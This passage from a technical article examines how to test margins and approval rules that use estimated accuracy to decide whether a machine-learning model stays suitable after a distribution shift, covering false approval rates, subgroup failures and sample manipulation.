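|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.84 | at least 0.10 | 0.04 | INCONCLUSIVE |
| B | 0.80 | 0.82 | can be 0 | 0.12 | SUITABLE |

Estimator A overestimates source accuracy by ten points, but most of that error also appears on the target, so it cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other. Estimator B may be perfectly calibrated on the source, but its estimate rises when accuracy falls. Source ECE therefore wrongly ranks B above A. A can still lead to a false approval, because with a tolerance of seven points it would approve this model, whose accuracy has fallen by ten.

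The low false approval rate for the largest probability is informative only alongside how often it approved sound models, because a filter that never returns SUITABLE has a false approval rate of zero.

### What pooled rates and reused folds can show

A false approval rate averaged over thousands of runs depends on which models the experiment included. Suppose a test wrongly approves 40% of the models that are less than half a point past the limit and none that are further past it. If 2% of the degraded models in an experiment are that close to the limit, the average rate is 0.8%. If half of them are, the same test has an average rate of 20%.

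An acceptable average can also hide a population on which the test always fails. A pooled false-approval rate of 5% could mean that the test approves the degraded model 5% of the time on each of 20 populations, or that it always does so on one population and never on the other 19. In the second case, the test is useless to a user whose data resemble that one population.

Reusing the same folds makes the results look more precise than they are. The 28,980 runs contain only 46 different user folds, and the three models probably make many of the same mistakes. A measured rate of 5% would have a standard error of about 0.1 points if all the runs were independent, but about three points with 46 independent observations, and probably more here because the folds overlap. Similarly, even if all 46 folds had been separate populations on which models had lost more than three points, finding no false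 approvals would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate on such populations is below about 6%.

Pooling can also reward an estimator for the wrong ability. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines predictors of whether a software agent will fail at a task. Some predictors that used no information about the current run scored well across the pooled tasks, apparently because they could tell hard tasks from easy ones, but did no better than chance within a single task. A correctness estimator could similarly do well on the satellite images. The model's accuracy varied widely by year and region, so an estimator that merely recognised images from Africa would often give the right verdict, but it would miss a drop in accuracy on European images. Comparing different years within the same region would better test whether an estimator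 detects such drops.

### A test that a reviewer can run

To test whether a margin works, a reviewer needs several labelled populations that resemble future deployments, such as 20 hospitals or 20 months of traffic. Each needs a few thousand labels, so the test suits a provider with historical data. Nobody should have used these populations to fit the estimator, choose its signals or decide how many labels to collect.

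*READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way of qualifying software agents for use in companies, also selects a policy for human oversight on one set of cases and tests it on another. The policy qualifies only if a lower confidence bound on its reliability, rather than the measured value, meets the requirement.

For each population, the reviewer then carries out the following steps:

1. Calculate the model's true loss of accuracy from all the labels, and set the tolerance m equal to that loss. The model is then exactly at the limit.
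2. Draw a source sample, an unlabelled target sample and a small labelled target sample, all at random and with replacement. Drawing with replacement lets the reviewer treat the accuracy measured in step 1 as the truth.
3. Apply each approval rule to the same samples and record the verdicts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 2,000 times.
5. Do the same with m one, two and three points smaller, so that the model is past the limit, and with m several points larger, so that it ought to pass.

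The test moves the tolerance rather than the model because removing correct outputs until accuracy reaches the limit would also change the calibration error, which is the quantity under test. With a moving tolerance, every population can be tested at the boundary. This includes populations on which accuracy rose, since the formulas accept negative tolerances.

The rules to compare are no margin, the plug-in margin, a margin based on an upper confidence bound, and the test with one standard error for all the noise. A fifth rule should use only the labels and ignore the estimator. For the running example, with a tolerance of four points, 200 labels and an estimator that is five points too high on the target, the formulas given earlier predict these approval rates:

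| True loss | No margin | Plug-in margin | Upper bound (γ = α = 0.05) | One standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | over 99.9% | 42% | 3% | 5% |
| 5 points | over 99.9% | 27% | 1% | 2% |
| 6 points | over 99.9% | 16% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 7 points | over 99.9% | 8% | under 1% | under 1% |

If the real data give much higher false approval rates than the formulas for the last two rules, one of the assumptions is wrong. Most likely, the labelled sample is too small for the normal approximation or the cases are not independent. Drawing single cases at random hides dependence between cases because it breaks up any groups in the data, such as ten pictures of the same place. The reviewer should draw whole groups if the real samples will contain them.

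With 2,000 repetitions, a rule whose true false approval rate is 5% will usually have an observed rate between 4% and 6%. The reviewer should report the rate for each population, the worst rate, and the average.

The report also needs to give the share of acceptable models that each rule rejects. In the running example, the test with one standard error rejects an undegraded model 34% of the time, compared with about 42% for a test that uses the 200 labels alone. The estimator's only benefit is this reduction of about eight percentage points. If the labels alone do as well as the best margin on the reviewer's populations, the provider can drop the estimator and avoid its assumptions.

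### Testing a margin on a later population

The steps above test margins measured on the same population that the model will serve. A provider who plans to reuse a margin on a different population also has to test whether it still works there, by measuring it on one population and applying it to another.

Leave-one-out testing is uninformative for a margin equal to the largest error among past user populations. It checks whether each population's error exceeds the largest of the others, and only the population with the largest error can do so. With 20 populations, there is therefore exactly one failure, or 5%, whatever the data, unless there are ties. A more informative check goes through the populations in order of time, setting the margin from the earlier ones and applying it to the next. If failures become more frequent than 1 in K + 1, where K is the number of earlier populations, the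 errors are probably growing.

*JuryProbe* (2026) similarly tests old calibrations for panels of language models that judge whether claims are true without consulting a reference. In one experiment, the paper changed the stream of claims after the initial calibration and collected new labelled audits of 25, 50 or 95 items. It reported how many of ten data splits each audit flagged and the share of false claims the panel accepted if the old calibration stayed in force. Varying the number of labels would also be useful when testing margins. The paper notes that its results cover only the shifts it tested and do not establish safety under arbitrary drift.

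### Lessons from tests of monitors

A reviewer can adapt some of the tests used on monitoring systems, although monitors limit false alarms instead of false approvals. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) presents a monitor for question-answering systems whose components change during deployment. The monitor raises an alarm when the system's rate of missing the true answer rises above an allowed level. The paper tests it in three ways that would also suit an approval rule.

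It sets some of the simulated streams at exactly the allowed rate, where false alarms are most likely. It also includes deliberately invalid procedures. One of them sets the allowance after seeing the outcome, and it raised false alarms 15% of the time against a limit of 5%. A test that can't catch a rule known to be invalid would not catch an unknown flaw either. For margins, the plug-in rule can serve as the invalid rule, because with few labels it should fail when true accuracy is exactly at the approval threshold.

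The paper uses a separate labelled audit, with exact binomial bounds, to classify each shift as harmful, compatible with the allowance or ambiguous. Each stream switched to one of 14 subjects from an examination benchmark. Within 5,000 questions, the monitor raised an alarm on all 210 harmful streams and on none of the 192 compatible and 18 ambiguous ones. These 420 streams come from only 14 subjects, so they are not 420 independent tests. The ambiguous category is worth copying because the true loss of a population with only 500 labels is uncertain by a few points, and counting that population as clearly good or bad would distort the false approval rate.

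In simulations with an allowed miss rate of 10%, the monitor detected a rise to 12.3% in 60% of streams and a rise to 14.6% or more in about 99%. Reporting results by distance from the limit gives a decision-maker much more information than one overall rate.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) pairs every shifted stream with an unshifted one. Its monitor raised an alarm after the shift in 91.5% of 800 tests. The figure falls to 86.8% when a detection counts as valid only if the monitor also stayed silent on the paired unshifted stream. A reviewer can test approval rules the same way, passing a rule only if, with the same number of labels for each model, it withholds approval from the degraded model and approves a sound one.

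### Later work on estimated accuracy

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the suitability filter or a test of its adjusted tolerance. The closest later work is on estimating accuracy or detecting deterioration.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, present a monitor called D3M. They train a classifier whose last layer is a probability distribution over weights, so they can sample many slightly different versions of it. On source data, they record how strongly the most deviant version disagrees with the original. In deployment, D3M raises an alarm if this disagreement is higher than nearly all the recorded values. They tested it on medical records, photographs and tissue images, with both harmful and harmless shifts. Any test of a margin should also include harmless shifts, to measure how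 many good models the margin rejects. D3M does not compare the loss of accuracy with a tolerance, and its α is the rate of false alarms when nothing has changed, so its results don't show whether a margin prevents false approvals.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, present MOVAL, a tool that estimates accuracy and other measures from a model's own confidence. Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, its estimation error was 43% lower than that of earlier methods on real-world classification tasks and over 50% lower on segmentation (marking which pixels belong to an object). A smaller error can still be an overestimate. The test settings have labels, so they would be a good basis for the reviewer's procedure.

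*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) notes that a detector's average confidence may exceed its accuracy when radar echoes differ from the training data.

### Approvals that hide a failing subgroup

Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that their filter considers only average accuracy. If a subgroup makes up a share g of the target and accuracy on everyone else is unchanged, the subgroup's accuracy can fall by m / g before the average falls by the tolerance m. With a tolerance of four points, a subgroup that makes up 10% of the target can lose 40 points. A perfect margin does not prevent this, because the average is within the tolerance.

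Rare classes are a particular problem because a model can miss them entirely and still pass. Suppose 2% of patients are ill, and a model recognises 80% of them and 99% of the healthy ones. Its accuracy is 98.6%. A model that calls everybody healthy has an accuracy of 98.0%, so it would pass with a tolerance of one percentage point even though it finds nobody who is ill. Li and colleagues make the same point about accuracy, so MOVAL also estimates measures such as sensitivity, the share of real cases that the model finds.

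The correctness estimator can add to the problem. Li and colleagues explain that models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one. Ordinary calibration applies one correction to all classes, so it may get the average right while widening the gap between classes. MOVAL fits a separate correction for each class on labelled source data, so it still relies on the source being a good guide to the target.

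With labels, a provider can test the subgroups directly. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) compares tests for whether a changed language model has become worse on a set of tasks. One test pools the answers to all tasks, and another looks for the task with the most significant drop. Pooling was most powerful when the model had become worse across the tasks, but the second test was best when only one task was affected. Neither is a non-inferiority test, so a non-significant result does not justify approval.

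The provider can run a non-inferiority test in every subgroup and approve the model only if all of them pass. This needs no correction for the number of tests. If one subgroup has lost too much accuracy, the model can be approved only if that subgroup's test wrongly passes, which happens with probability at most α.

Testing each subgroup separately takes many more labels than testing average accuracy. With five equally accurate subgroups and 200 labels in each, an undegraded model would pass any one test 66% of the time but all five only 13% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing all five, the provider would need about 620 labels per subgroup, or 3,100 in total, compared with about 390 for a single test of the average. A wider tolerance for small subgroups reduces the number of labels needed, and it requires the decision-maker to state how large a loss they would accept for each subgroup.

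### Unrepresentative and manipulated samples

A user who wants to keep the model can easily break the filter's assumption of a representative sample by leaving out difficult cases. Suppose the average score in the running example is 0.88 and the lowest 5% of scores average 0.40. Deleting that 5% of cases raises the average to 0.905. The target estimate is then higher than the source estimate, although the model and its accuracy have not changed.

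Most such samples probably arise without cheating, but they affect the test the same way cheating would. A hospital may send only complete records, or a company may export the cases its staff have already closed, and both are likely to be easier than the rest.

The labelled sample is even easier to distort because it is smaller. If the user replaces ten wrong outputs in a sample of 200 with ten correct ones that have similar scores, the measured calibration error falls by five points. In the running example, that removes the whole margin, and the degraded model passes.

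A provider can reduce these risks by drawing both samples itself, at random, from a complete log of the model's outputs. If this isn't possible, the provider can compare the sample's scores with those of live traffic, which requires no labels. In the example above, the submitted average of 0.905 differs from the live average of 0.88 by about eight times the standard error of the test. The comparison fails if somebody has altered the inputs so that the model gives confident wrong answers, because the scores of the sample and the traffic then agree. In that case, the provider can detect the problem only by labeling randomly chosen live cases.

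### Signs that a margin is failing

Some signs are visible during normal operation, before anyone has repeated the full test:

- The estimated accuracy goes up on data that should be harder, such as pictures from a new region or a new type of camera. The single-signal results show that this can happen even when accuracy has fallen.
- Approvals of borderline models become more frequent as the unlabelled sample grows, although the number of labels stays the same. The rule is probably ignoring the noise in the labels.
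- The measured calibration error is higher in each new labelled sample than in the one before, so the margin in use is always too small.
- The verdict changes when the provider swaps the source test set for another one from the same population. The model is then close to the limit, or the test is underestimating its own noise.
- Complaints or manual corrections come mostly from one group of users while the average stays within the tolerance.
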